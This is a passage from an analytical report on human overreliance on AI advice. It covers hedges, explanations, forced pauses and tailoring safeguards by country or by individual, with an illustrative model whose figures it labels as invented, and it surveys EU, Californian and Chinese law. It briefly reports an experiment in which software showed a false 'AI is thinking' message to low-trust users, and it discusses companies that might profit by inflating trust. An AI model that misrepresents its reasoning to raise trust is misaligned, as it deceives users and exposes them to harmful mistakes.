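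Adding hedges can therefore reduce reliance, but it improves users' judgement only if the model hedges more when it is wrong. In Rathi and colleagues' tests, GPT-4o was only slightly more accurate when it used strong wording, and two Llama models were no more accurate. A user who relied on the Llama models' hedges would have rejected right and wrong answers at about the same rate. Those models date from 2024, and newer ones may hedge more accurately.

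The effect of a hedge also depends on the language. Rathi and colleagues' bilingual participants relied on hedged answers about as often in French and German as in English, but more often in Japanese. Hedges are common in Japanese, so readers may take them as normal speech rather than a sign of doubt. The experiment can't show whether the hedges helped people avoid wrong answers, because participants never saw the full answers.

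### Explanations

An explanation can help people check an answer, but they may not think checking is worth the effort. In *Explanations can reduce overreliance on AI systems during decision-making*, Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2023) tested this idea in five studies with 731 people. Overreliance depended on how hard the task was, how hard the explanation was to use, and how much money people could earn. The researchers suggest that some explanations have no effect because they don't make checking much easier.

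On this account, people check an answer if the loss they expect from not checking is greater than the cost of checking:

believed chance of a mistake × cost of a mistake > cost of checking

Explanations may be least helpful to the people who trust AI most. Suppose a mistake wastes 30 minutes, and an explanation cuts the time to check an answer from five minutes to two. Someone who thinks 10% of answers are wrong expects to lose three minutes per unchecked answer, so they will check only with the explanation. Someone who thinks 20% are wrong would check anyway, but the explanation saves them three minutes each time. Someone who thinks only 2% are wrong won't check even with the explanation.

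In the meal experiment, the AI's explanations did not reveal its mistakes. When the AI was wrong, it had overlooked the ingredient with the most carbohydrates, but its explanation described the flavour and carbohydrate content of possible substitutes. People could have found the mistake by comparing the AI's list of ingredients with the photograph, but few did.

Explanations can also persuade people that a wrong answer is right. *Who Does What?* cites research by Steyvers and colleagues in which explanations led people to overestimate the accuracy of language models. This fits the earlier result that tutors no longer had a clear advantage over other people when a wrong suggestion came with only a written explanation. A useful explanation has to make mistakes easier to see. A link to a source does this if the source contradicts the answer.

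### Making people decide first or wait

Cognitive forcing designs make people think before they can accept an answer. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) traces the idea to medicine and aviation, where checklists and "diagnostic time-outs" interrupt quick judgements.

Buçinca and colleagues tested three such designs in the meal experiment. Depending on the design, people had to click to see the AI's suggestion, make their own choice before seeing it, or wait 30 seconds for it. The AI was wrong on a quarter of the questions. The table shows how often people chose the right ingredient to remove. The last row is an estimate based on the other two.

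| | No AI | Suggestion shown at once | Forcing designs |
|---|---|---|---|
| All questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| AI wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| AI right (estimate) | 40% | 72% | 67% |

When the AI was wrong, forcing lowered the share of people who followed it from 64% to 48%, but people subjected to forcing still did much worse than people without AI. Forcing seems to have made people miss some right answers too, which would explain why overall accuracy barely changed. Vasconcelos and colleagues also describe the experiment as reducing reliance on both right and wrong suggestions. But reliance fell by about 16 points for wrong suggestions and only about five for right ones, so forcing didn't simply make people reject all suggestions more often.

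Forcing would compare less well with showing suggestions immediately if the AI were more accurate. If people behaved the same way with an AI that was right 95% of the time, they would choose the right ingredient about 69% of the time when they saw suggestions immediately, and 65% with forcing. The three forcing designs did not differ significantly, so the experiment gives no reason to prefer a 30-second wait to the other two.

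Buçinca and colleagues also divided participants by their need for cognition, which is how much they enjoy effortful thinking. They concluded that forcing mostly helped people who enjoy such thinking, and might therefore widen the gap between the two groups.

| When the AI was wrong | Suggestion shown at once | Forcing designs |
|---|---|---|
| High need for cognition: right ingredient removed | 8% | 29% |
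| Low need for cognition: right ingredient removed | 9% | 26% |
| High need for cognition: whole task right | 2% | 11% |
| Low need for cognition: whole task right | 3% | 6% |

The evidence for this conclusion is weak. Both groups became much better at finding the right ingredient to remove. On the full task, which also included choosing the best replacement, the improvement was statistically significant only in the group with a high need for cognition. As with the chatbot experiments in different countries, this doesn't show that the effects differ, because the gap between the two groups' improvements is six points, with a margin of error of roughly eight. *Offline Reinforcement Learning for Adaptive Support in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* still cites the finding as a reason to consider need for cognition when adapting support to each user.

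When suggestions appeared immediately, people who enjoy effortful thinking followed 77% of the wrong ones. People who enjoy it less followed 50%, but more often made mistakes of their own. The first group also trusted and liked the forcing designs less, while the second group's ratings hardly changed.

Later tests have had mixed results:

- De Jong, Paananen and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive Forcing for Better Decision-Making*, gave people only part of an explanation, so that they had to work out the rest. In two studies, with 264 people finding shortest paths and 210 correcting spelling and grammar, this reduced overreliance.
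- In *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, the version without a final answer made people do the last step of the AI's calculation themselves. In the estimation task, the share who moved at all towards a better estimate fell from 91% to 67%, and the share who moved towards a worse one fell from 85% to 57%.

The estimation result shows how forcing can become just an obstacle. If advice takes too much work to use, people may ignore it without judging whether it is right. Most experiments on other measures also involve a kind of forcing, because participants usually answer before they see the AI's advice. A disclaimer or confidence display may therefore work differently for someone who asks a chatbot without first thinking of an answer.

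### Tests on more than one population

In the experiment in *Mitigating the impact of biased artificial intelligence in emergency decision-making*, 438 clinicians and 516 non-experts decided whether to send medical help or the police to mental health emergencies. Without AI, neither group's decisions were biased. When a biased AI recommended what to do, both groups called the police more often for African-American or Muslim men. When the AI only flagged features of the case, without recommending a decision, both groups' decisions stayed unbiased.

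This is evidence for giving experts and non-experts the same safeguard, at least against this kind of bias. A flag might also make users less likely to follow good recommendations, which would matter more with an AI that was usually right.

No experiment appears to have given the same warning, confidence display or forced pause to people in several countries or age groups and measured how many right and wrong answers they accepted. The bilingual experiment comes closest, but it compares the same people across languages and does not separate right answers from wrong ones.

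The example of the trusting and wary users leads to a testable prediction. If people in Finland are warier than people in Nigeria but equally good at spotting mistakes, a general warning should lead Finns to reject more right answers for each mistake they avoid. If Finns are warier because they are better at spotting mistakes, the difference could be smaller or reversed.

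## One setting for all, by group, or by individual

For each mistake it prevents, a general warning leads wary users to miss more right answers than trusting users do. A designer could therefore do better by warning only the users who benefit, but would have to identify them. A user's country is easy to observe, while individual habits take time and data to learn. A small model shows how much each approach could help.

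### An illustrative model

Apart from the mix of users, all the figures in this model are invented:

- The AI is right 90% of the time, so 1,000 answers include 100 wrong ones.
- Trusting users accept 95% of right answers and 60% of wrong ones. Wary users accept 60% and 20%.
- The measure, such as a warning, cuts acceptance of wrong answers by a third and of right answers by a tenth.
- Accepting a wrong answer does six times as much harm as losing a right one.

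| Per 1,000 answers | Trusting user | Wary user |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers avoided | 20 | 6.7 |
| Right answers lost | 85.5 | 54 |
| Net gain, in right answers | (6 × 20) − 85.5 = +34.5 | (6 × 6.7) − 54 = −14 |

For the mix of users, suppose that the trusting ones are those who told Ipsos in 2026 that they trust AI tools and so don't check their work: 63% of people in India and 23% in the United States. The measure then gains an average of 16.6 per user in India and loses 2.8 in the United States. If the two countries had equal numbers of users, the three settings would compare as follows:

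| Setting | Who gets the measure | Average gain per user |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform | Everyone | 6.9 |
| Group | Everyone in India, nobody in the United States | 8.3 |
| Individual | Trusting users in both countries | 14.8 |

Perfect individual targeting would add 8.0 to the uniform gain, and targeting by country adds only 1.4, or 18% of that.

### Why country is a weak guide

Country settings add little because people within a country differ widely. Two randomly chosen Indians would give different answers to the Ipsos question 47% of the time. For an Indian and an American, the figure is not much higher, at 57%.

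The same comparison can cover all the countries at once. If a share *p* of people agree with a statement, the total variance in their answers is *p*(1 − *p*), and the part that country accounts for is:

variance of the countries' shares / *p*(1 − *p*)

Across the 32 countries in the Ipsos survey, the average share is 31% and the standard deviation of the national shares is about 11 percentage points. Country therefore accounts for roughly 6% of the variance (0.11² / (0.31 × 0.69)), and the other 94% is between people in the same country. For India and the United States alone, which are unusually far apart, country accounts for 16%.

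Knowing a user's country is slightly more useful for a yes-or-no decision than one would expect from the 6%, because a designer only needs to know whether the measure does more good than harm in that country. In the model, it does if more than 29% of users there are trusting. If the 32 national shares of trusting users followed a bell curve, country settings would capture about 17% of what perfect individual targeting could add, close to the result for India and the United States.

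A country rule based on that threshold can also depend on who was surveyed. The American figure of 23% covers all adults, but in the earlier Ipsos poll of Americans who use AI tools, 29% said they don't check the AI's work. At 29%, the measure would break even in the United States, and country settings would have no advantage over a uniform one.

One objection to country settings is that they stereotype people. In the model, 37% of Indian users would get a measure that harms them because of how other Indians answered a survey. A defender could reply that country settings are wrong for 30% of all users, while a uniform measure is wrong for 57%, namely all the wary users in both countries.

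This reply is correct about the totals but leaves out who loses from the change. Moving from the uniform setting to country settings changes nothing for Indians. It spares each wary American a loss of 14, but each trusting American loses a gain of 34.5 and goes unprotected because most other Americans are wary. A wary Indian also has a new complaint, since an equally wary American no longer has to put up with the measure. People can't change a country setting by using AI differently, as they could if the setting depended on their own behaviour. Whether a company may treat people differently by country depends partly on equality law.

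### When group settings do better

How the three settings compare depends heavily on the assumptions. Each row of the next table changes one assumption and keeps the others the same. The uniform setting gives the measure to everyone or to nobody, whichever is better.

| Assumption changed | Uniform | By country | By individual | Share of possible improvement captured by country |
|---|---|---|---|---|
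| None | 6.9 | 8.3 | 14.8 | 18% |
| A mistake costs 5 lost right answers | 0 | 0.7 | 6.2 | 12% |
| A mistake costs 5.5 | 0.7 | 4.5 | 10.5 | 39% |
| A mistake costs 7 | 19.3 | 19.3 | 23.4 | 0% |
| 90% of one country is trusting and 10% of the other | 10.3 | 14.8 | 17.3 | 65% |
| The measure loses only 5% of accepted right answers | 40.6 | 40.6 | 40.6 | Nothing to capture |
| The AI is right 80% of the time | 88.8 | 88.8 | 88.8 | Nothing to capture |

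The choice depends mostly on how much harm a mistake does. If a mistake does less harm than losing about 4.3 right answers, the safeguard harms even trusting users, and nobody should get it. If it does more harm than losing 8.1, even wary users benefit, and everyone should get it. Tailoring helps only between those figures, and country settings help only between 4.9 and 6.3. A designer should therefore start with what the AI is used for, since everyone may need a pause before a drug dose but nobody needs one before a dinner recipe.

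Country settings do best when a uniform measure does about as much good as harm, as when a mistake counts as a loss of 5.5. But even this result depends heavily on the choice of two very different countries. Across 32 countries with the spread Ipsos found, country settings would achieve at most about a fifth of the possible improvement.

Setting safeguards by group is much more useful when the group's members have similar levels of trust. No country in the Ipsos survey comes close to having 90% of its people trust AI, but a smaller group might reach that level, such as new employees whose manager has told them to follow the software.

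A better safeguard can also make tailoring unnecessary. If a warning makes people reject only 5% of the right answers they would otherwise have accepted, it helps both kinds of user. A company may therefore gain more by improving its warning than by working out who should see it.

Lower accuracy has a similar effect, which supports one kind of group setting. If an AI is right 90% of the time in English but 80% in another language, everyone who uses it in that language should get the safeguard, including wary users. This rule is based on the system's accuracy in that language, so it assumes nothing about the users' character.

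Individual settings also require software to distinguish trusting users from wary ones. If the software were equally accurate for both groups, it would need to classify about 71% of users correctly to beat country settings, and 65% to beat the uniform setting.

### Adjusting to a user's trust

*Adjust for Trust* (Srinivasan and Thomason, 2025) is the most direct test of adapting safeguards to trust. Laypeople answered school science questions and doctors diagnosed invented patients, each working through 30 problems with a simulated AI. For each problem, they gave an answer, saw the AI's suggestion and its confidence, answered again, and learned the correct answer. They then rated their trust in the AI from 0 to 10.

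Doctors' trust in this particular AI was closely related to their reliance on it. They accepted 26% of its wrong diagnoses when their trust was high and 8% when it was lower. They rejected 68% of its correct diagnoses when their trust was low and 40% when it was higher. This link is much clearer than the one between populations' stated trust and their behaviour, perhaps partly because the doctors were rating a system they had just used, with the right answers in front of them. The researchers also report correlations of 0.80 to 0.95 between trust and acceptance of advice, but these compare averages at each level of trust, which hides most of the variation between people.

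The software used the ratings to decide when to step in. If trust was below 5, it added an explanation supporting the AI's answer. If trust was above 8, it added a counter-explanation, which gave reasons the answer might be wrong. In a version with a real language model, Llama 3.1 8B, these were the results:

| | No adjustment | Adjusted to trust |
|---|---|---|
| Right advice rejected when trust was low | 65% | 44% |
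| Wrong advice accepted when trust was high | 56% | 42% |
| Accuracy when trust was low or high | 58% | 68% |

Showing explanations all the time worked less well. The doctors were less accurate with constant supporting explanations than with none. When the AI was overconfident, people with high trust did worse with constant counter-explanations than with no intervention. Srinivasan and Thomason suspect that people who see supporting explanations all the time also see many misleading ones, and stop trusting them.

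A forced ten-second pause also reduced overreliance when the software applied it only at moments of high trust. But the experiment had no group that paused on every question, so it doesn't show that an adaptive pause works better than a uniform one.

These results are promising but uncertain. Each version had only 20 or 30 participants, all from the United Kingdom or the United States. The main comparisons also cover only moments when trust was high or low, and an intervention can change which users those moments include. For example, if counter-explanations made careless users lose trust, the remaining high-trust users would look more careful even if nobody had improved.

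The biggest practical obstacle is that ordinary users don't rate their trust after every answer. Srinivasan and Thomason tried to estimate trust from how each session went. They scored each method with F1, which combines the share of high-trust moments a method finds with the share of its high-trust predictions that are right. A perfect score is 1, and no method scored above 0.5 for either high or low trust. However, four of the five methods used only how well the AI and the user had done and how confident the AI was. They left out whether the user had followed the AI's advice, which is the behaviour a safeguard is meant to change.

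### Adjusting to overreliance

Software can measure overreliance directly instead of measuring trust. Swaroop, Buçinca and colleagues (2025) did this in *Personalising AI assistance based on overreliance rate in AI-assisted decision making*. They used probe questions, in which the AI deliberately gave a wrong answer, and checked whether the user accepted it. Participants had 20 minutes to prescribe medicines to as many imaginary aliens as possible by solving a logic puzzle for each.

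In the first experiment, two probes predicted with 92% accuracy whether someone was in the more overreliant half of the 147 participants. Adding personality, response time and overall reliance on the AI did not improve the prediction. Easy probes worked better than hard ones, because almost anyone may accept a wrong answer to a hard question. The 92% may be too high, since the probes seem to have counted towards the overreliance score they were predicting, but it is far above the 71% required for an individual setting in the model.

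The second experiment used two probes, which took about six minutes, to classify 526 people, and then varied how they got help. Under the personalised policy, overreliers saw the AI's suggestion only when the AI was certain. Careful users saw every suggestion, usually straight away, but had to answer first when the puzzle was easy and the AI was certain. Other participants got the policy meant for the opposite group, saw every suggestion straight away, or got a random mixture. The table shows people's accuracy relative to the AI's, in percentage points, and how long they spent on each puzzle.

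| Policy | Overreliers | Careful users |
|---|---|---|
| Personalised | +3 (33 seconds) | +5 (51 seconds) |
| Meant for the opposite group | −3 (38 seconds) | +8 (40 seconds) |
| Suggestion always shown first | −3 (31 seconds) | +9 (44 seconds) |
| Random mixture | −10 (39 seconds) | +9 (49 seconds) |

Personalisation significantly improved accuracy among overreliers, but not among participants as a whole. It also made careful users slower than they were when they always saw the suggestion first.

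A stronger argument against personalisation is that careful users in the table did at least as well with the "opposite" policy, the one designed for overreliers, as with their own, and took significantly less time. If everyone had received the overreliers' policy, average accuracy would have been about six points above the AI's, compared with four under personalisation, and the average puzzle would have taken about 37 seconds instead of 42. The difference in accuracy could be due to chance, but the experiment still gives little reason to prefer the personalised policy to a uniform rule of hiding uncertain suggestions.

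That rule had an unrealistic advantage because Swaroop and colleagues set up the AI to be uncertain exactly when it was wrong, so hiding its uncertain suggestions hid all its mistakes. A real system can only flag answers that are more likely to be wrong.

Flagging answers that are likely to be wrong, even imperfectly, could help more than tailoring the measure to each user. Suppose that, in the model, the AI can flag half of its wrong answers and a tenth of its right ones, and everyone gets the measure only on flagged answers. Trusting users gain 51.5 and wary users gain 14.6, for an average of 30.4. That is twice the gain from perfect individual targeting, and the measure interrupts only 14% of answers. The setting is the same for everyone, so it needs no data about users. But it depends on the AI's confidence being a useful guide to whether its answers are right, and for some models in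 African languages it barely is.

*Offline Reinforcement Learning for Adaptive Support in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, by some of the same researchers, adapts AI help to both the answer and the person. The researchers recorded how 142 people chose exercise plans for imaginary patients with different kinds of AI help. Software then learned from these records when to offer a recommendation with an explanation, an explanation alone, help on request, or nothing. It considered the AI's uncertainty, the person's knowledge and how much they enjoy effortful thinking.

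In two further experiments, with 316 and 964 people, the software's choices led to significantly more accurate decisions than always giving a recommendation and explanation, always giving an explanation alone, or choosing at random. This is the best evidence that adaptive support can beat fixed support. But *Offline Reinforcement Learning for Adaptive Support in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* does not compare this software with a version that responded only to the AI's uncertainty, so it can't show how much of the benefit came from using information about the person.

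The research shows that people need different help in one respect. Those who enjoy effortful thinking were more than twice as likely as others to ask for help when it was available on request, so a safeguard that hides the AI's advice behind a button may leave other people without any advice.

The system also needed a lot of information about each user. According to Harvard's engineering school, participants took a test of their skill at the task and answered survey questions before they started. An employer could ask staff to do this, but few people would do it before asking a chatbot about a headache.

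### New users

When someone first uses a system, there is no data for choosing an individual setting. In the model, though, ten answers are enough to classify most users correctly, which weakens the case for starting with their country's setting. Trusting users accept 91.5% of all answers and wary users 56%. If the software classifies anyone who accepts at least eight of their first ten answers as trusting, it correctly classifies 95% of trusting users and 89% of wary ones, without any data on which answers were right. The average gain is about 13, compared with 14.8 for perfect targeting.

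Starting with a country-level setting would add almost nothing while the software gathers enough data to adjust to each user. It yields 1.4 more right answers per 1,000 than the uniform setting, so using it for the first ten answers would gain each user 0.014 of a right answer. A group starting point would matter more for a service that people use once or twice, such as a tool for contesting a parking fine, because the software would never have enough data to adjust to each person.

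Real users are harder to classify than those in the model. If an AI is right 90% of the time, someone who accepts every right answer and rejects every wrong one also accepts 90% of answers, so counting acceptances would misclassify this ideal user as a trusting one. The software needs data on how people respond to wrong answers, but only one answer in ten is wrong, and perhaps nobody knows which.

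Probes solve this problem, but they involve deliberately giving people wrong answers. Swaroop and colleagues note that airport baggage screening already uses similar tests. A hospital could run probes on old cases, where a wrong answer can't hurt a patient, but doctors may be more careful if they know they are being tested.

The warning also changes the behaviour that the software measures. Once trusting users in the model get the warning, they accept about 81% of answers instead of 91.5%. If the software applied the same test to their next ten answers, it would classify about three in ten of these users as wary and turn their warnings off. It therefore needs a lower threshold for classifying users as trusting while the warning is on.

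Changing the settings early can have side effects too. In the first alien experiment, careful users spent ten minutes with a mixture of AI help and learned to check its suggestions. Afterwards they accepted about 22% of wrong suggestions, whichever policy they got. In the second experiment, the policy changed sooner, and careful users accepted 41% of wrong suggestions under the personalised policy, compared with 18% under the random mixture. This analysis was exploratory, but it suggests that software that quickly labels people as careful may make them less careful.

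A person labeled an overrelier on one task may not overrely on another. An earlier paper, *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure*, found that overreliance was stable within a session, but Swaroop and colleagues expect it to vary with the task and even the day. Overreliers in their experiments reported putting in less effort, so the label may partly reflect low effort in a paid online study. The same people might be much more careful with their own money or health.

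### Monitoring and commercial misuse

Individual settings require software to monitor what each person does. A log showing that a nurse accepted seven of ten wrong suggestions could help protect patients, but a manager could also use it to discipline the nurse. If staff expect this, they may reject a few good suggestions to look careful, which harms patients and makes the data unreliable.

Companies can reduce this risk by collecting less data. The simple rule in the model needs only a count of how many of the last ten answers the user accepted, which the user's device could store and then delete. It doesn't need the user's nationality, age or conversations. A country setting needs no behavioural data, so someone who values privacy over accuracy could reasonably prefer it, though a uniform setting is even more private.

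Srinivasan and Thomason recommend telling people when an AI is modelling their trust. A company could go further and show users their own results, for example that they accepted four of the AI's last five wrong answers in a training exercise. This treats users as able to correct a habit. Caplin and colleagues estimate that AI help would have narrowed the performance gap between people judging ages from photographs nearly twice as much as it did if those people had known their own ability accurately. They did not test feedback, however, and people may not change their behaviour when they see their results.

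A company could also use the same data to increase trust. Software that can tell which users are wary can show them more persuasive explanations, whether or not the answers deserve that trust. Srinivasan and Thomason tested something close to this. When people's trust was low, the software displayed a ten-second message saying the AI was thinking, although it was doing no extra reasoning. The message did not help. The researchers say they do not condone using such models of users to manipulate people by misrepresenting what the AI believes.

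Raising trust can help or harm the user, depending on how harmful mistakes are. If a wary user in the model became a trusting one, they would accept 315 more right answers and 40 more wrong ones per 1,000. If accepting a wrong answer does as much harm as six right answers do good, the user gains the equivalent of 75 right answers. If it does as much harm as ten, the user loses the equivalent of 85. The company sees the same 63% rise in accepted answers in both cases. If it earns money from use, it has a reason to encourage trust even where mistakes are very harmful, and it won't see the harm in its usage figures.

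Surveys of users might not reveal it either. *Annie, Are You Okay?* (2026), a study of AI advice that adapts its style and content to the user, points out that people's decisions can change without a matching change in their opinion of the AI. An outside auditor would therefore need to test whether a personalised system changes how many right and wrong answers people accept, and separate out the results for users the company has classified as wary.

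## Which groups the law treats differently

Most legal safeguards against misplaced trust in AI are the same for everyone. When lawmakers single out groups, they usually do so by age, and sometimes by disability, poverty or job. The main laws on the subject in the European Union, California and China do not adjust any safeguard to how much a population trusts AI, how people score on AI literacy tests, or their culture.

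| Law | Same for everyone | Different for some people |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Telling people that they are dealing with an AI | Ban on exploiting vulnerability due to age, disability, or social or economic situation; staff training that reflects what staff know |
| EU consumer law | Protection for the "average consumer" | Stricter standard for people vulnerable because of infirmity, age or credulity |
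| California's SB 243 | Notice that a companion chatbot is not human, if a reasonable person would be misled | Known minors always get the notice, plus a reminder every three hours |
| China's rules on humanlike AI | Notice that the service is AI; reminder every two hours | Limits for minors, guidance for older people, extra reminders for users who seem too dependent |

### The EU's AI Act

Article 5 of the AI Act bans AI systems that exploit vulnerabilities due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation. The ban applies if the system materially distorts people's behaviour in a way that causes significant harm or is reasonably likely to. A chatbot that steers people deep in debt towards ruinous loans would probably break this rule. The company need not have intended the harm, because the ban covers a system's effects as well as its objectives.

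The ban on exploitation doesn't require companies to give anyone a stronger safeguard. If a chatbot gives everyone the same wrong answer in the same confident tone, it is hard to argue that the chatbot exploits old age, even if older users believe the answer more often. High trust in AI is not on the ban's list of vulnerabilities, so a company that took advantage of a trusting population would break the ban only if it also exploited a listed vulnerability, such as poverty.

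Article 4 of the EU's AI Act comes closest to varying a safeguard by how much people know. It originally required companies to do their best to ensure that their staff had sufficient AI literacy. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, weakened this duty in July 2026. Companies now have to support the development of AI literacy, but don't have to guarantee that anyone reaches a particular level. They must still consider people's technical knowledge, experience, education and training, and the context in which they use the AI. A hospital might therefore give its nurses and its software engineers different courses on the same diagnostic tool. The duty covers only people who operate AI for the company, not its customers, and nobody has to test what those operators know.

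Article 14 is the part of the EU AI Act that deals most directly with overreliance. It requires providers of high-risk systems, such as software for screening job applicants, to design them so that human overseers can remain aware of automation bias, which the Act describes as a tendency to rely too much on a system's output. The duty is the same whoever the overseers are. Because it concerns awareness, a provider could comply without showing that overseers accept fewer wrong answers.

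Article 50 requires providers to make sure people know when they are interacting with an AI, unless this is obvious to someone "reasonably well-informed, observant and circumspect". The Act's preamble adds that if a system is also meant for people who are vulnerable because of age or disability, providers should consider their characteristics. This disclosure identifies the source of an answer but, like the labels discussed earlier, doesn't help anyone tell whether the answer is right.

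The omnibus affected the four articles differently:

| Article | Change in July 2026 | Date of application |
|---|---|---|
| 4 (AI literacy) | Weaker duty | Already applies |
| 5 (exploiting vulnerability) | None to this ban, though the EU added bans on AI-generated intimate images without consent and child sexual abuse material | February 2025 |
| 14 (human oversight) | Delayed | December 2027 for uses such as hiring; August 2028 for AI in certain regulated products |
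| 50 (disclosure) | More time for older systems to mark generated content, until 2 December 2026 | August 2026 |

As of December 2026, the Act's clearest provision on overreliance is therefore at least a year from taking effect. Even then, it will not apply to most high-risk systems already on the market unless their design changes significantly. But systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030.

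### Average and vulnerable consumers

The "reasonably well-informed, observant and circumspect" person in Article 50 comes from EU consumer law. Under the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive of 2005, courts usually ask whether a sales practice would distort the decisions of an average consumer with these qualities. A court can decide this without a survey of how people behave, because the test is not statistical. The average consumer need not be perfectly rational. In a 2024 case about Compass Banca, an Italian lender, the EU's Court of Justice accepted that cognitive biases can impair such a person's decisions.

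The court applies a stricter standard if the trader could reasonably have foreseen that a practice was likely to distort the decisions only of a clearly identifiable group who are particularly vulnerable because of mental or physical infirmity, age or credulity. It then considers how the practice would affect an average member of that group. Suppose a company advertises a chatbot that "never makes mistakes" about medicines, and could have foreseen that people with dementia would believe the claim. The company could not defend itself by showing that most adults would disbelieve it.

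Credulity is the closest legal equivalent to excessive baseline trust. But a country with high average trust in AI is unlikely to count as a clearly identifiable group of credulous people. Even in India, 37% of respondents to the Ipsos survey did not agree that they trust AI tools and so don't check their work.

The consumer law directive tells courts to consider social, cultural and linguistic factors when they decide how an average consumer would react. In 2000, in a case about a firming cream with the word "lifting" in its name, the Court of Justice said that a German court should check whether such factors gave the word a different meaning for German consumers. A court could ask a similar question about a chatbot whose translated hedges sound more certain in one language than in another. It would be judging one company's wording in one market after a complaint, not setting a rule that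 people from some cultures need longer pauses.

### California's and China's rules on companion chatbots

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025), which took effect in January 2026, requires operators of companion chatbots to give clear notice that a chatbot is not human if a reasonable person would be misled into thinking it was. Skadden's *New California ‘Companion Chatbot’ Law* (2025) notes that the law doesn't explain how to apply this test, and suggests that companies may want to give the notice anyway. If the operator knows that a user is a minor, it must disclose that the chatbot is AI whether or not anyone would be misled. It must also remind the minor at least every three hours that the chatbot is not human and that they should take a break.

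An earlier version of California's SB 243 treated users more alike. As the bill stood in July 2025, chatbots would have had to disclose that they were artificial before any interaction and every three hours during long ones, according to a legislative analysis (California Legislature, *SB 243*, 2025). The final law kept the repeated reminders only for known minors.

China issued its rules on humanlike AI on 10 April 2026, and they took effect on 15 July. A full Japanese translation, シティユーワ法律事務所's *人工知能擬人化インタラクティブサービス管理暫定弁法* (2026), shows that they combine uniform, group and individual settings:

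- Providers must tell all users that they are dealing with an AI, and remind them of how long they have been using it after every two hours of continuous use.
- They may not offer minors virtual relatives or partners, and they need a parent's or guardian's consent to offer other humanlike services to children under 14. They must also provide a minor mode with options such as time limits.
- They must give older people guidance on healthy use, display risks prominently and respond promptly to requests for help. The rules don't specify an age at which someone counts as older.
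- If any user shows signs of excessive dependence or addiction, they must display a conspicuous reminder that an AI is producing the content.

Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026) lists the two-hour reminder among the duties towards users who show signs of dependence, but the full text of the rules applies it to all users.

Suppose an adult and a 15-year-old each talk to a companion chatbot for seven hours without a break. Under California's law, the adult gets no time-based reminders, and the teenager gets two if the operator knows the teenager's age. Under China's law, both get three reminders, and the teenager's chatbot can't play a girlfriend or boyfriend.

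The reminder for dependent users is the closest these laws come to an individual setting, because it responds to a person's behaviour, whatever their age or nationality. But dependence is different from overreliance. A lonely user may talk to a chatbot all night and ignore its advice, and an occasional user may accept every wrong answer.

Both laws also exclude many of the AI uses studied in research on overreliance. Unless a service involves continuing emotional interaction, China's rules exclude customer service, question answering, work assistants, education and scientific research, so they don't protect a pupil who copies a wrong answer from a homework assistant. California's law excludes bots used only for purposes such as customer service, productivity or technical assistance.

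### Settings based on origin, territory, language or behaviour

Equality law would limit how a company could choose which groups get longer pauses or stronger warnings. Ethnic origin is the hardest basis to defend. The EU's Racial Equality Directive bans less favourable treatment because of racial or ethnic origin in services offered to the public, and allows almost no justification for direct discrimination. A user given a forced pause or a general warning because of their ethnicity would have a plausible complaint, even if the company argued that the safeguard was a benefit. A pause takes time, and a general warning can make wary people reject correct answers.

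The Racial Equality Directive doesn't cover nationality, but other EU rules restrict discrimination between EU citizens by nationality. The Services Directive requires objective reasons for offering customers different terms because of their nationality or place of residence. It is unclear whether a warning counts as one of those terms. A survey showing that Romanians trust AI slightly more than Danes would be a poor objective reason, since it doesn't measure how much either group relies on AI.

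A rule based on territory applies to everyone in a place, wherever they come from. If Finland required a ten-second pause and Norway did not, a Nigerian living in Helsinki would get the pause and a Finn living in Oslo would not. If the rule were instead based on origin and covered Finns, the Finn would get the pause in both cities. Countries already have different laws on many subjects, and residents can vote to change theirs, although foreign residents often can't.

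Where people live can still serve as a substitute for their ethnicity. In the CHEZ case, an electricity company in Bulgaria placed meters six or seven metres above the ground in a mostly Roma district, where it said tampering was common, and at 1.7 metres elsewhere. A shopkeeper who was not Roma complained that she could not read her meter. In 2015, the Court of Justice held that she could rely on the Racial Equality Directive. It left the final decision to the Bulgarian court but described the practice as offensive and stigmatising. A company that gave stronger AI warnings in districts with many immigrants would face a similar objection, even if it never recorded anyone's ethnicity.

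A rule based on language depends on which language a person is using at the time. The Nigerian in Helsinki would get a warning about lower accuracy when writing in Yoruba, but not when writing in English. Such a rule may affect some ethnic groups more than others, which can amount to indirect discrimination, but EU law allows this if the rule is an appropriate and necessary way to achieve a legitimate aim. Measured differences in accuracy would be good evidence that the rule meets this test, but a belief that Yoruba speakers are too trusting would not. California's Unruh Civil Rights Act lists primary language among its protected characteristics, so a company there would need to be especially careful to tie the warning to the system's performance.

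Data protection law creates a separate problem, because a company has to know or guess a person's trait before it can adjust safeguards to it. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) generally bans using data about ethnic origin, health or religion without explicit consent or another specific exception. In 2022, the Court of Justice held that the same protection covers information that reveals a sensitive trait indirectly, such as the published name of an official's partner, which could reveal the official's sexual orientation. Software that inferred ethnicity from a surname, or failing memory from the way someone types, would therefore probably be using sensitive data.

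The GDPR does not list trust in AI as a sensitive trait, so a company has more freedom to infer it from whether users check the AI's answers. The company still needs a legal basis, must tell people what it does and may collect only the data it needs. *Explaining Digital Omnibus* (Rijo, 2026) describes the European Commission's November 2025 proposal to amend the GDPR, which may change some of these rules.

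The AI Act already let providers of high-risk AI systems process sensitive data to detect and correct bias. The omnibus extended this exception to providers of other AI systems and to companies that use AI systems, where the processing is strictly necessary and meets conditions that include deleting the data afterwards. A company might therefore be able to use data on ethnicity to find out whether its system gives some groups worse answers, but the exception doesn't allow it to keep a record of each user's ethnicity and adjust their warnings to match.

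China's general rules on algorithms restrict different treatment mainly in prices and other commercial terms. *中国人工智能监管法规全景解析* (解, 任 and 周, 2026) explains that rules from 2022 ban unreasonable differences in these terms based on consumers' preferences or habits. The same rules also require services suited to older people.

### Arguments about protecting groups

The main argument for protecting a group is that its members face greater risks or are less able to protect themselves. Children fit this description well because they have less experience to compare an answer with, and adults make many of their important decisions for them. *给“AI陪伴”划定安全边界* (钟, 2026), an article in the overseas edition of the *People's Daily*, cites a 2025 survey of more than 8,500 Chinese schoolchildren, which found that nearly half turned to AI when something was troubling them.

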